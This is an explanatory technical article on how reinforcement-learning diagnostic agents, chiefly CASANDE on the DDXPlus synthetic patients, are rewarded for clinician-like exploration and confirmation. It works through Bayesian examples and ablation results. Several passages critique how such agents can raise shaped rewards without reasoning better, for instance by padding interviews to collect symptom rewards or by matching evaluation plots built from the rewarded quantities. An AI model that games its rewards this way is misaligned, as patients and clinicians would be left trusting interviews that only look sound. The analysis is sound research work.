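# Rewarding diagnostic agents for reasoning like clinicians, and how such rewards can distort what they learn

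## Diagnosis as a sequence of questions, and what a reward does

A diagnostic agent is a computer program that questions a patient, orders tests and names a disease. Some learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent works through many practice patients, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The obvious thing to reward is a correct diagnosis. Some designers also reward the way the agent reaches it, for instance by considering several diseases early on and narrowing them down later, because textbooks describe good doctors as thinking this way.

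Such rewards measure reasoning only indirectly. They depend on quantities a computer can calculate, such as how far the agent's probabilities moved after a question, and an agent can sometimes increase them without reasoning any better. How much this matters is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. Most of the empirical evidence comes from simulated patients and old cases replayed on a computer, not from clinics.

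### One patient, four questions

A patient sees a general practitioner about chest pain. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only four explanations: pain from the muscles and ribs (chest wall syndrome), an interrupted blood supply to the heart (acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks), a disorder of the oesophagus such as reflux, and a respiratory disease.

The doctor has some idea of the odds before asking anything. *Causes of chest pain in primary care* (Haasenritter, Biroga and colleagues, 2015) reviewed studies of patients with chest pain. In the more reliable studies, chest wall syndrome accounted for 24.5 to 49.8% of cases, respiratory disease for 10.3 to 18.2%, oesophageal disorders for 6.0 to 7.1%, and acute coronary syndrome for 1.5 to 3.6%. Choosing a value within each range and rescaling the four to add up to 100% gives a starting point of roughly 67%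 chest wall, 18% respiratory, 10% oesophageal and 5% coronary. This list of probabilities is a belief. The diseases on it that remain plausible make up the differential diagnosis, or differential.

Each answer then changes the belief by Bayes' rule. Take the probability of each disease, multiply it by how often patients with that disease give that answer, and rescale so that the total is one again. For a belief $b$, a question $a$ and an answer $o$, the new probability of disease $d$ is

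$$b'(d) = \frac{P(o \mid d, a)\, b(d)}{\sum_{d'} P(o \mid d', a)\, b(d')}$$

The doctor presses on the patient's chest and finds no tenderness. *Diagnostic accuracy of signs and symptoms in acute coronary syndrome* (Raat, Nees and Vaes, 2024) reports that 93% of patients with the syndrome lack this tenderness, compared with 66% of patients without the syndrome. So the coronary entry becomes 0.05 × 0.93 = 0.047. If 55% of chest wall patients also lack it, their entry becomes 0.67 × 0.55 = 0.369. The four products add up to 0.672, and dividing by that total gives 7% for acute coronary syndrome and 55% for chest wall syndrome. After three more questions, the belief matches the last row of the table.

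| Finding | Share of patients with / without acute coronary syndrome who have it | Chest wall | Acute coronary | Oesophageal | Respiratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain only | – | 67% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Chest wall not tender | 93% / 66% | 55% | 7% | 14% | 24% |
| Sweating | 36% / 25% | 40% | 9% | 10% | 40% |
| Pain spreads to the right arm | 21% / 8% | 45% | 24% | 6% | 25% |
| Pain feels oppressive | 68% / 54% | 39% | 28% | 7% | 26% |

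The second column gives the pooled estimates from Raat and colleagues. Those estimates do not separate patients without the syndrome by disease, so the disease-specific figures behind the other three columns are illustrative, chosen to average out to the published ones. The calculation also treats the four findings as independent once the disease is known, although real symptoms are not. The right-arm estimate comes from a single study.

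Even so, the probabilities change much as they do in practice. The answers to four questions have raised the chance of a dangerous disease more than fivefold without making it the most likely one, and three diseases are still serious possibilities. A doctor would now want an electrocardiogram and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* recommends using symptoms alongside those same two tests.

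The conclusion depends on the starting probability as well as the answers. Haasenritter and colleagues cite an earlier review, mostly of hospital and emergency department studies, in which the median share of chest pain patients with acute coronary syndrome or a heart attack was 37%. Starting from 37%, the same four answers lead to 81% instead of 28%, though 81% is only a rough figure because the symptom frequencies would probably change with the setting too. The starting probability also depends on the patient's sex. In *Gender differences in presentation and diagnosis of chest pain in primary care*, coronary heart disease was the final diagnosis for 17.2% of the men and 13.0% of the women.

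### A hidden disease, and the belief that stands in for it

The mathematics for this kind of problem, the partially observable Markov decision process, dates to the 1960s. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) introduces it with the example of a patient whose first complaints could fit several diseases. The physician can wait, order tests or go straight to a treatment such as surgery.

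An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions and rewards. The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In a consultation, an action is a question, a test or the decision to stop and name a disease, and the agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose among them. The disease is part of the state, so an agent that could see the whole state would have nothing to diagnose. Instead, the agent sees a series of answers that depend only loosely on the disease. For example, many people with healthy hearts sweat, and most people with acute coronary syndrome do not.

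The agent could instead act on the entire record of questions and answers, but that record grows with every turn. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* why the belief is enough. It is a sufficient statistic, which means that once the agent has the correct belief, knowing more about the past would not improve its estimate of the present state. If two patients' different histories lead the agent to the same belief, it should therefore make the same next move for both. The agent can then treat the belief as the state of a new decision problem in which nothing is hidden.

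A repeated question brings the same answer, so an agent with a belief over diseases alone must also remember which questions it has already asked. Hauskrecht adds that the belief is not sufficient when observations arrive late, as they do when a blood sample is still at the laboratory. The agent also needs the probability of every disease, not just the name of the most likely one. A patient with a 39% probability of a chest wall cause and a 28% probability of a coronary cause needs different handling from one with a 95% probability of a chest wall cause, though the most likely cause is the same.

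In this new problem, the reward for an action is averaged over the possible diagnoses, weighted by the probability the agent gives each one. If a correct diagnosis earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the 39% probability of chest wall syndrome at the end of the table makes naming it worth 0.39. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may appear to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so 39% means 39 patients in 100. Their argument depends on that correctness, which is not guaranteed when an agent learns its beliefs from data or writes them out in prose.

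Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) gives the standard results that the problem is PSPACE-hard with a fixed number of turns, which in practice rules out an efficient general method, and undecidable with no limit on the turns. Designers of medical agents mostly let the agent learn a policy by trial and error instead, which requires a reward.

### Rewards at the end and rewards on the way

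What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over the whole consultation, with later rewards counting for a little less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.95, a correct diagnosis gets a reward of 1, and each question gets a reward of −0.02. An agent that asks four questions and then names the right disease has a return of about 0.74. If it names the wrong one, the return is about −0.07.

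An agent that asks nothing and diagnoses everyone with "chest wall syndrome" is right 67% of the time, for an average return of 0.67. To beat it, the agent that asks four questions has to be right in about 91% of cases. The agent that asks nothing also misses every heart attack, but this barely affects its return because heart attacks and related conditions make up only 5% of the patients. A designer can fix some of this by lowering the penalty for each question or raising the penalty for a missed coronary case. But a reward that depends only on the final result, an outcome reward, still carries very little information about each choice, because an agent can guess wrong after four excellent questions or guess right after four useless ones.

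This becomes a serious obstacle with realistic numbers of questions. In *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning*, Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on synthetic patients with 49 possible diseases and 223 possible questions, and allowed it up to 30 turns per patient. There are about 2.4 billion ways to choose and order the first four questions alone. An agent that receives a single reward at the end needs a great many patients to learn which of its choices contributed to that reward.

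The usual remedy is to add an auxiliary reward $F$, also called a shaping term, to the main reward $R$, so that the agent trains on $R' = R + F$. When $F$ depends on intermediate steps, it is called a process reward. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent 1 for a correct final diagnosis and up to 0.4 more for ordering useful tests. The cap keeps the extra credit from outweighing the diagnosis.

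A process reward can also distinguish behaviours that an outcome reward scores equally. The chest pain patient's four findings lead to the same final belief in any order, because the order of multiplication does not change the result, but the beliefs in between differ. If the doctor had asked about the right arm first, the probability of chest wall syndrome would have risen to 71% after one question instead of falling to 55%. An outcome reward gives both orders the same expected value. A reward on the belief trajectory, the sequence of beliefs from first turn to last, generally gives them different values, so an agent trained on it has a reason to prefer one order.

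### Faster learning, or different behaviour

Designers add auxiliary rewards for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is to help the agent reach the same goal with fewer practice patients, and the second is to change what the agent does once it has learned.

With unlimited training, an extra reward (a shaping term) meant only to speed up learning should make no difference by the end, because an agent trained without it should have caught up. A shaping term meant to change behaviour has failed if the agent ends up acting just as it would have anyway. Mathematical guarantees that a shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged are therefore good news for a designer who wants faster learning, but a problem for one who wants different behaviour.

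Terms that mimic clinicians mostly belong with the second motive. Fansi Tchango and colleagues write that they use shaping to "induce a bias" towards doctors' reasoning, and their results show why speed was not the issue. One earlier system, trained to name the single true disease, put it first for 99% of their synthetic patients after about seven questions, which left hardly any accuracy to gain. Yet it scored only 31% on a measure of how well its list of diseases matched the reference differential, the list that the dataset supplies as the right answer. The researchers argue that doctors will not trust a system that skips the differential. That may well be true, but they assumed it when they designed their system, and they chose which features of doctors' reasoning to imitate on the advice of the one physician who worked with them.

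A single reward can also serve more than one purpose. The credit for useful tests in *MedAction* gives the agent more frequent feedback and also steers it towards some tests and away from others.

Such terms imitate the hypothetico-deductive method, the textbook account of diagnostic reasoning. Early in the encounter, the physician forms one or a few hypotheses, then gathers information to confirm or refute them, refining them until the differential narrows. Psychologists developed this account in the 1970s by having physicians and students think aloud while they dealt with standardised patients, according to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*. Many medical schools now teach the method through problem-based learning, according to *Not so elementary*. *Transforming clinical reasoning* describes it as Bayesian in principle, though clinicians rarely calculate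 a probability. Fansi Tchango and colleagues divide the process into exploration, when questions keep several diseases under consideration, and confirmation, when questions strengthen the differential that has emerged. They add that once a severe disease becomes plausible, the doctor asks questions to rule it out even if other diseases are likelier. For the chest pain patient, that means asking about a cardiac cause even while its probability is only 5 or 10%. The method describes diagnosis in general but does not explain expertise. Later studies found that students used it too, and that experts differed from them in the quality of their hypotheses, according to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*.

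### A network that classifies and a model that writes

CASANDE, the agent that Fansi Tchango and colleagues built, is a small neural network with two branches that share a summary of the patient's age, sex and answers so far. One branch estimates the return from asking each remaining question and from stopping now. The other is a classifier that gives a probability for each of the 49 diseases at every turn, and these probabilities are the agent's belief. The classifier learns by comparing its final output with the reference differential, while the questioning branch learns from reward. Part of that reward, including the exploration and confirmation terms, depends on the classifier's output, so the agent's beliefs help determine the reward for its questions.

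Hsu and colleagues use a language model instead, with patients drawn from 2,896 published case reports. The model receives the initial complaint and examination, then orders tests over at most eight turns. In each turn it writes out its reasoning, a ranked differential with a sentence on each disease, the most important question to settle, the tests to order, and whether it is finished. If the case report contains a requested test, the model gets the documented result. Otherwise it is told that the test is unavailable, even if the request was sensible.

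In their formal description, the written differential is the agent's belief, a loose approximation to the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. For reinforcement learning they simplified further by having the agent order at most one test per turn and state only its current best diagnosis, which hides the rest of the list. The format also affects what a designer can reward. Each of CASANDE's beliefs is a list of numbers over the same 49 diseases, so a standard formula gives the distance between any two. For written diagnoses, the designer must first define distance, and Hsu and colleagues count the links between diseases in a medical knowledge graph.

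## A reward for exploring first and confirming later

CASANDE introduced the idea of rewarding a diagnostic agent for exploring first and confirming later. Earlier agents also received extra rewards, as Fansi Tchango and colleagues acknowledge, but for other behavior, such as uncovering symptoms the patient had or becoming more certain of the disease.

### The four terms

Let $b_t$ be the agent's belief at turn $t$, $s_t$ everything it knows about the patient by then, and $s_\perp$ the state in which the consultation is over. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The exploration reward for a question is

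$$R_{\text{Ex}} = \mathbb{1}[s_{t+1} \neq s_\perp]\; w_{\text{Ex}}(t)\; \mathrm{JSD}(b_t, b_{t+1})$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To calculate it for beliefs $p$ and $q$, take their average $m$ and then average how far each of them lies from $m$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_d p(d)\log\frac{p(d)}{m(d)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_d q(d)\log\frac{q(d)}{m(d)}$$

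The divergence is 0 when an answer leaves the belief unchanged. With natural logarithms, it reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the agent switches from certainty about one disease to certainty about another. For the chest pain patient, learning that the chest wall was not tender moved the belief by 0.008, and learning that the pain spread to the right arm moved it by 0.030. The weight $w_{\text{Ex}}(t)$ shrinks as the consultation goes on, so the same movement earns less later. The exploration term is the only one of the four that does not use the reference differential, so a move towards the wrong diseases earns as much as an equal move towards the right ones. The formula also does not include the number of diseases still open.

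The confirmation reward does use the reference differential, $y$:

$$R_{\text{Co}} = -\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1} \neq s_\perp]\; w_{\text{Co}}(t)\,\big(\gamma\, \mathrm{CE}(b_{t+1}, y) - \mathrm{CE}(b_t, y)\big), \qquad \mathrm{CE}(b,y) = -\sum_d y(d)\log b(d)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the belief assigns less probability to the diseases in the reference, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here 0.99. The agent earns a positive reward for a question when the answer brings its belief closer to $y$. One synthetic patient has a reference differential of 54% for early HIV infection, 35% for Chagas disease (a parasitic infection) and 10% for scombroid poisoning, which comes from spoiled fish. An agent that assigns a third to each disease has a cross-entropy of 1.10. If an answer moves its belief exactly to the reference, the cross-entropy falls to 0.93, the minimum for this patient,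 and the agent earns 0.18 at full weight. Fansi Tchango and colleagues modelled the term on potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, but the usual guarantee doesn't apply here because the term's weight changes.

The severity reward concerns severe diseases that do not belong in the patient's differential. $\mathit{SevOut}_t$ counts those with a probability below 1% in both the reference and the agent's own list.

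$$R_{\text{Sev}} = \mathbb{1}[s_{t+1} \neq s_\perp \text{ and } \mathit{SevOut}_{t+1} \neq \mathit{SevOut}_t]\,\big(\gamma\, \mathit{SevOut}_{t+1} - \mathit{SevOut}_t\big)$$

If an answer drops a disease and so raises the count from 10 to 11, the term is worth 0.89. If a later answer brings that disease back, the agent loses 1.1, so it gains nothing by dropping and readmitting it.

The classification reward arrives once, at the end:

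$$R_{\text{Cl}} = \mathbb{1}[s_{t+1} = s_\perp]\; V(s_t, y), \qquad V(s_t, y) = -\mathrm{CE}(b_t, y) + w_{\text{si}}\,\frac{\mathit{SevIn}_t}{\mathit{Sev}_y}$$

Here $\mathit{Sev}_y$ is the number of severe diseases in the reference, $\mathit{SevIn}_t$ is how many of those the agent lists, and the weight $w_{\text{si}}$ is 1. During training, the agent also learns to estimate at each turn the $V$ it would get by stopping there, and it uses that estimate to decide when to stop.

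The questioning branch trains on the sum

$$R' = R + 12\,R_{\text{Ex}} + R_{\text{Co}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{Sev}} + R_{\text{Cl}}$$

The main reward $R$ is based on the agent's questions and the patient's answers, not on the diagnosis. Each question subtracts 0.5, and the agent gains 2 if the patient has the symptom or risk factor it asked about, so a positive answer gives a net reward of 1.5. A negative answer brings no further penalty because the designers could not tell useful negative answers from useless ones.

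According to *H-DDx* (2025), a study of how to score differentials, the average patient in this dataset has about ten symptoms and three items of medical history. The agent learns one of these at the start. Finding the other twelve adds 24 to its reward, or about 14 after subtracting the penalty for 20 questions. For the patient with possible HIV, going from equal probabilities for all 49 diseases to a perfect prediction raises the classification reward by only about 3. Confidently excluding a disease in the reference can lower the reward by much more than that, but a thorough search for symptoms is still a large part of what this reward encourages, even without the exploration term.

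### A timetable for the two phases

The weights $w_{\text{Ex}}$ and $w_{\text{Co}}$ divide the consultation into phases. Both use the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A turn $t$ out of a maximum of $T$ first becomes a point on a scale from $x_{\min}$ to $x_{\max}$:

$$u(t) = x_{\min} + \frac{t\,(x_{\max}-x_{\min})}{T}, \qquad w_{\text{Ex}}(t) = \sigma\big(-(u(t)+\Delta_{\text{Ex}})\big), \qquad w_{\text{Co}}(t) = \sigma\big(u(t)+\Delta_{\text{Co}}\big)$$

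The offsets $\Delta_{\text{Ex}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{Co}}$ determine when each curve passes its midpoint. The published settings are 30 turns, a scale from −13 to 13, and offsets of 9 and 4. These give $w_{\text{Ex}}(t) = \sigma(4 - 0.867t)$ and $w_{\text{Co}}(t) = \sigma(0.867t - 9)$. The exploration weight falls to one half at about turn 4.6, and the confirmation weight rises to one half at about turn 10.4.

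| Turn | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration weight | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Confirmation weight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The agent gets little reward from either term for a few questions between the two phases, since both weights are below 0.08 at turn 7.5. More importantly, the weights depend only on the turn number, whereas doctors presumably move from exploring to confirming when the evidence allows it. The schedule still favors exploration after three questions even if the answers have settled the diagnosis, and it favors confirmation after fifteen even if the diagnosis is still unclear.

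With the multiplier of 12, the first question can earn at most about 8 for exploration, if it completely reverses the belief. The tenderness question, asked first, would have earned the chest pain doctor 0.09, and the right-arm question, asked third, would have earned 0.32. Both are less than the 0.5 penalty for asking a question. The exploration term therefore favours questions that change beliefs sharply, and CASANDE's beliefs did change a great deal.

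### The results on synthetic patients

All the published results come from simulated patients. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) presents its dataset as a resource for telemedicine systems that question a patient before a doctor reviews the exchange. The dataset has more than a million patients for training and about 140,000 each for validation (choosing settings) and the final test. The CASANDE team used it because the datasets in earlier work lacked reference differential diagnoses.

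The team compared CASANDE with four other systems. AARLC is also a reinforcement-learning agent, with an extra reward for reducing the entropy, or spread, of its disease probabilities. Diaformer learns to generate a sequence of symptoms to ask about, much as a language model generates words. BASD learns which question to ask next from simulated half-finished interviews. BED needs no training and picks the question with the largest expected effect on its disease probabilities. The team had to modify all four because they were designed for yes-or-no symptoms and a single true disease. They trained every system except BED in two versions, one to reproduce the reference differential and one to name the true disease.

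The main measure is the F1 score of the final differential, calculated after diseases with a probability of 1% or less are removed. It combines the share of the agent's diseases that are in the reference with the share of the reference diseases that the agent found, and it ignores their order. In one published interview, with a 49-year-old man in pain, the reference ranks a pancreatic tumour first and CASANDE ranks a ruptured oesophagus first, but the F1 score is perfect because both lists contain the same eight diseases. The severity score in the table similarly combines the share of severe diseases the agent rightly included with the share it rightly left out.

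| System | Questions | F1 of differential (%) | Severity score (%) | Positive findings uncovered (%) | True disease first (%) | True disease on list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Target: reference differential* | | | | | | |
| CASANDE | 19.71 | 94.24 | 73.88 | 98.39 | 69.70 | 99.77 |
| Diaformer | 18.41 | 83.30 | 69.32 | 92.92 | 73.62 | 99.01 |
| AARLC | 25.75 | 78.24 | 69.43 | 54.55 | 75.39 | 99.92 |
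| BASD | 17.86 | 83.69 | 65.06 | 88.18 | 67.71 | 99.30 |
| *Target: true disease* | | | | | | |
| CASANDE | 19.53 | 30.84 | 10.62 | 98.07 | 98.80 | 99.46 |
| Diaformer | 18.45 | 30.38 | 19.90 | 92.61 | 91.81 | 96.28 |
| AARLC | 6.73 | 31.28 | 10.96 | 32.78 | 99.21 | 99.97 |
| BASD | 17.99 | 31.31 | 10.81 | 88.45 | 97.15 | 98.82 |
| BED | 5.47 | 31.01 | 10.78 | 18.62 | 99.47 | 99.76 |

CASANDE beats the next best system by more than 10 points on the differential. Changing the target from the true disease to the reference differential makes a larger difference, raising CASANDE from 31% to 94% and the other trained systems by around 50 points. They also become worse at putting the true disease first, because the reference does not always put it first. Fansi Tchango and colleagues regard that measure as irrelevant for a system that aims at the differential.

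The CASANDE paper also says that CASANDE had the longest interviews, and attributes this to the agent's imitation of doctors. But in the paper's table, the version of AARLC trained to predict the differential diagnosis asked roughly six more questions than CASANDE.

### How much the rewards contributed

To find out which of the four terms matter, the team removed them one at a time and retrained the system, a procedure called ablation. They trained each version three times and evaluated it on the validation patients.

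| Terms in use | Questions | F1 of differential (%) | Severity score (%) | Positive findings uncovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.56 | 93.11 | 73.55 | 98.24 |
| Classification only | 17.79 | 93.48 | 73.33 | 98.32 |
| All except classification | 19.09 | 94.26 | 74.19 | 98.34 |
| All except exploration | 18.01 | 94.49 | 73.92 | 98.48 |
| All except confirmation | 18.91 | 94.16 | 73.86 | 98.54 |
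| All four | 19.71 | 94.24 | 73.88 | 98.39 |

With all four terms off, the agent already scores 93.11, which would beat BASD, the best of the other systems, by 9.4 points. The four terms together add 1.1 more, so roughly nine-tenths of CASANDE's lead does not come from shaping. The comparison is slightly uncertain because it draws on two tables, one labeled as test patients and the other as validation patients, that give identical figures for the full system. A labeling error would hardly change a gap of this size.

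The experiment does not identify where the rest of the lead comes from. One likely source is the ordinary reward of 2 for each positive finding. Even without shaping, CASANDE uncovers 98% of its patients' positive findings, compared with 55 to 93% for the other systems that aim at the differential, and a classifier that sees more of the evidence should produce a better list. AARLC also differs from CASANDE in using separate networks for questioning and classifying and a different rule for when to stop.

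The exploration reward performs worst. Removing only this reward gives the highest F1 score in the table, 94.49, with 1.7 fewer questions per patient. The F1 difference is within the variation between runs, so the reward probably doesn't harm the final differential, but there is no sign that it helps.

Most of the small gain from shaping may come from the severity reward. This explanation fits the results of Fansi Tchango and colleagues and is simpler than their own. They conclude from the lower scores with most terms off that each term contributes "complementary information". The table has no version that lacks only the severity term, but a separate set of runs does. With the severity weight at 0 and the other three terms on, F1 was 93.24, almost as low as with no shaping at all. It rose to 93.76 at a weight of 0.5 and 94.12 at 0.75, then fell to 93.66 at 1. Removing any one of the other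 three terms caused practically no loss. Each figure in the severity series comes from a single run, so this evidence is only suggestive. The team attributes the drop at the highest weight to the term rewarding the agent for ruling out severe diseases but not for ruling in the right ones.

Changing the other weights had even smaller effects. Lowering the exploration weight from 12 to 8 shortened the interview from 19.92 questions to 18.69 and lowered F1 from 94.12 to 93.90. Halving the confirmation weight lowered F1 to 93.55, and doubling it gave 93.86. With the halved weight, the agent's belief also began to move more again late in the interview, the opposite of what the designers wanted.

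Two further runs tested the timetable. In one, the offsets changed to 7 and 2, which delays both midpoints by about 2.3 turns. F1 rose to 94.53, but the interviews lengthened to 22.82 questions. In the other, offsets of −20 and 20 kept both weights above 0.99 throughout, so the agent had no separate phases and received full rewards for changing its belief and for settling it at the same time, two aims the team describes as contradictory. This agent asked 23.02 questions, found slightly fewer of the positive findings (97.72% against 98.80%) and changed its belief less at the start. Its F1 score was 94.17, which is no worse than with the phases in order. These runs do not show that exploring first and confirming later leads to a better differential. The order seems to shorten the interview by about three questions, but only compared with an agent that gets both rewards all the time. The agent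 with neither reward asks fewer questions than any of them.

### Plots of the quantities being rewarded

The team's main evidence that CASANDE reasons like a doctor is a plot of how its belief develops. The plot uses two scores:

$$\text{exploration score}_t = 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(b_{t-1}\,\|\,b_t)}, \qquad \text{confirmation score}_t = e^{-\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,b_t)}$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_d p(d)\log\big(p(d)/q(d)\big)$, the one-sided distance that appears twice in the Jensen-Shannon formula. A high exploration score means the latest answer changed the belief a lot, and a high confirmation score means the belief is close to the reference. The team's ideal agent starts with high exploration and low confirmation and ends with low exploration and high confirmation. CASANDE follows this path more closely than any of the other systems.

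But these are nearly the same quantities that CASANDE received rewards for. Cross-entropy splits into two parts,

$$\mathrm{CE}(b,y) = H(y) + \mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,b)$$

and the first part, the entropy $H(y)$ of the reference, is fixed for each patient. The confirmation score is therefore just the cross-entropy from the confirmation reward on a different scale. The exploration score uses a different formula from the exploration reward, but both measure the change between consecutive beliefs and both are zero exactly when nothing changes. The severity score has the same problem. One of its ingredients is $\mathit{SevOut}$ divided by a constant for each patient, and the other is the fraction $\mathit{SevIn}_t/\mathit{Sev}_y$ from the classification reward.

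The team reasonably checked that the agent had learned what it was supposed to learn, using patients it had never met, and the plots show that training worked. But they aren't independent evidence that the interviews are good, because an agent that had found a way to move its belief early and settle it late without interviewing well would produce the same curve. The path from one corner of the plot to the other is the designers' idea of how a doctor's belief would move, and the plot includes no measurements of real doctors.

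The agent follows part of this path even without shaping. With all four terms turned off, it still ended close to the reference differential, because its classifier trains on reference differentials. Its exploration score fell faster, however. Any system that gathers evidence competently will tend to revise its conclusions less as it goes along.

Three published interviews list the differential at every turn, which makes the scores easier to interpret. In the second, a 20-year-old man has chest pain that worsens when he breathes in deeply. His reference differential contains a possible heart attack, a blood clot in the lung and a collapsed lung, all severe. CASANDE's list includes all three at the start. At turn 3 the agent asks whether the pain spreads anywhere, he says no, and all three disappear, leaving pancreatic cancer, scombroid poisoning, Chagas disease, a severe allergic reaction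 and anaemia. The heart attack and the clot return one question later. By turn 5 the list has 33 diseases.

A doctor who stopped considering a heart attack because the pain stayed in one place would worry colleagues. The agent earns exploration reward both when heart attack drops off its list and when it returns, while the weight on that reward is still above one half. The swings may arise simply because the classifier is trained only on finished interviews, never directly on partial ones. Fansi Tchango and colleagues describe the early changes in all three interviews as exploration. They add that the differential tends to stay the same towards the end, but this patient's list still has 19 diseases after turn 15 and shrinks to the correct three after the last answer.

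The opposite happens in the first interview, with a 31-year-old woman who feels dizzy. CASANDE arrives at the correct four diseases at turn 4, when the confirmation weight is still close to zero, and then asks twelve more questions without changing the list. It may have been confirming the list, as the team suggests. But an agent would also behave this way if it received 2 points for every further symptom or risk factor it found, and this patient had several left to find.

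### One physician and twenty interviews

The only human judgement of CASANDE comes from the physician who had advised on its design. The physician chose six statements, read interviews with 20 randomly selected test patients, and rated their agreement with each statement for each interview from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The information is useful for continuing the assessment | 4.50 |
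| The agent asks enough questions | 4.35 |
| The questions allow a differential diagnosis | 4.20 |
| The questions are relevant | 3.90 |
| The questions resemble the physician's own | 3.50 |
| The sequence seems logical | 3.25 |

The physician thought the information would be useful in practice and would have been happy to take over where the agent stopped. The two lowest ratings were for logical order and similarity to the physician's own questions, the qualities that a reward for doctor-like interviews should have improved most.

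The physician attributed the lower ratings to the number of diseases involved. A doctor trained in acute care considers thousands of conditions, while CASANDE has to distinguish only 49, so the best questions for it are different. For the same reason, the physician had not expected the agent to ask questions in a similar order to a doctor, and thought order mattered less anyway because staff rearrange the findings by body system when they write up the chart. It was still possible to follow which diseases the agent was considering at each step.

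This explanation is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the project's purpose. If the best order of questions for 49 diseases is not a doctor's order, then either the agent should not imitate doctors or the dataset is too small to tell whether it does. The one interview with the lowest possible rating for order shows how odd the sequence could be. A 25-year-old man, whose reference differential begins with HIV, reports losing weight without meaning to. CASANDE asks him twelve questions in a row about pain and a rash, including how precisely he can locate the pain and whether the rash is swollen, before asking about fever and then whether he has had sex with an HIV-positive partner.

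The ratings do not show what the shaping achieved, because the physician saw no interviews from the unshaped agent or the other systems. A blind comparison of CASANDE with and without its exploration and confirmation terms would have tested this directly. Fansi Tchango and colleagues say that judging doctors' trust properly would require other doctors and a deployed system, and that results on synthetic patients may not carry over to real ones.

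### What later researchers took up

*H-DDx* describes DDXPlus as widely adopted, but none of the later work on the dataset appears to have reused or retested CASANDE's four reward terms. *DDxT* (2023) reports an F1 score of 94.72 for the differential from a model that generates the list of diseases. This is slightly above CASANDE's 94.24, but the paper compares its model only with AARLC and BASD. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), a range of general and medical language models reach the right diagnosis in about 81 to 95% of DDXPlus cases. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) tests a system on 490 DDXPlus patients and compares choosing the first question by clinical risk with choosing it by entropy. The risk-based choice is closer to a doctor's worry about missing something dangerous than to a schedule of exploring first and confirming later.

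Hsu and colleagues also found that rewarding the steps an agent takes changed the rewarded behaviour more than the final accuracy. They tried two versions of their reward for useful tests, one of which also took account of whether the agent's diagnosis moved closer to the right one. With that version, the diagnosis moved further from the right one after 4.6% of tests, down from 15.2%. Accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.77 on one set of cases and stayed at 0.73 on the other.

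The closest relative of CASANDE's timetable is in Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, who trained a language model on 959 pathology cases. The model writes a ranked list of $n$ diseases and requests tests. If the true disease is at position $i$, the list earns

$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

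and if the true disease is missing it earns nothing. The parameter $\tau$ is 0.8 when the model has only the initial information and 1.5 once test results are in. Hua and colleagues intend the lower value to encourage a broad differential early on and the higher value to enforce precision later. A list of five with the right disease on top earns 0.71 in the early phase and 0.50 in the late one, compared with 1 for naming that disease alone. Extra candidates are indeed cheaper early on.

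Whatever the value of $\tau$, however, the model does best on this term by naming only the disease to which it assigns the highest probability. The fractions for positions 1 to $n$ add up to 1, so the expected reward for a list is a weighted average of the probabilities of the diseases on it, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. A separate bonus of 0.1 for requesting tests that can tell the candidates apart gives the model a reason to name a second disease, since earning it presumably requires at least two candidates. With that bonus, listing two diseases yields a higher expected reward than listing one if their probabilities are within about 45 percentage points of each other in the early phase, or within about 29 in the late phase.

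## Other ways to reward diagnostic reasoning

CASANDE rewards changes in the agent's belief early in the interview and closeness to a reference differential later. Other designs reward the symptoms an agent uncovers, the certainty it reaches, its progress towards the right disease, or when it commits to a diagnosis. The same patient answer can earn a large reward under one design and nothing under another.

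### Finding symptoms

A simulated patient typically has a handful of symptoms out of several hundred, so an untrained agent asks question after question and hears "no". Peng, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *REFUEL*, dealt with this by rewarding the agent for symptoms that the patient turns out to have. Their shaping term is the discounted change in a count:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t), \qquad \Phi(s) = \lambda \times (\text{number of symptoms found so far})$$

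With $\gamma$ close to 1, the agent receives a reward of about $\lambda$ for a "yes" and roughly nothing for a "no". Its network also learns to reconstruct the patient's full set of symptoms from the ones it has found, and this teaches it which symptoms tend to occur together.

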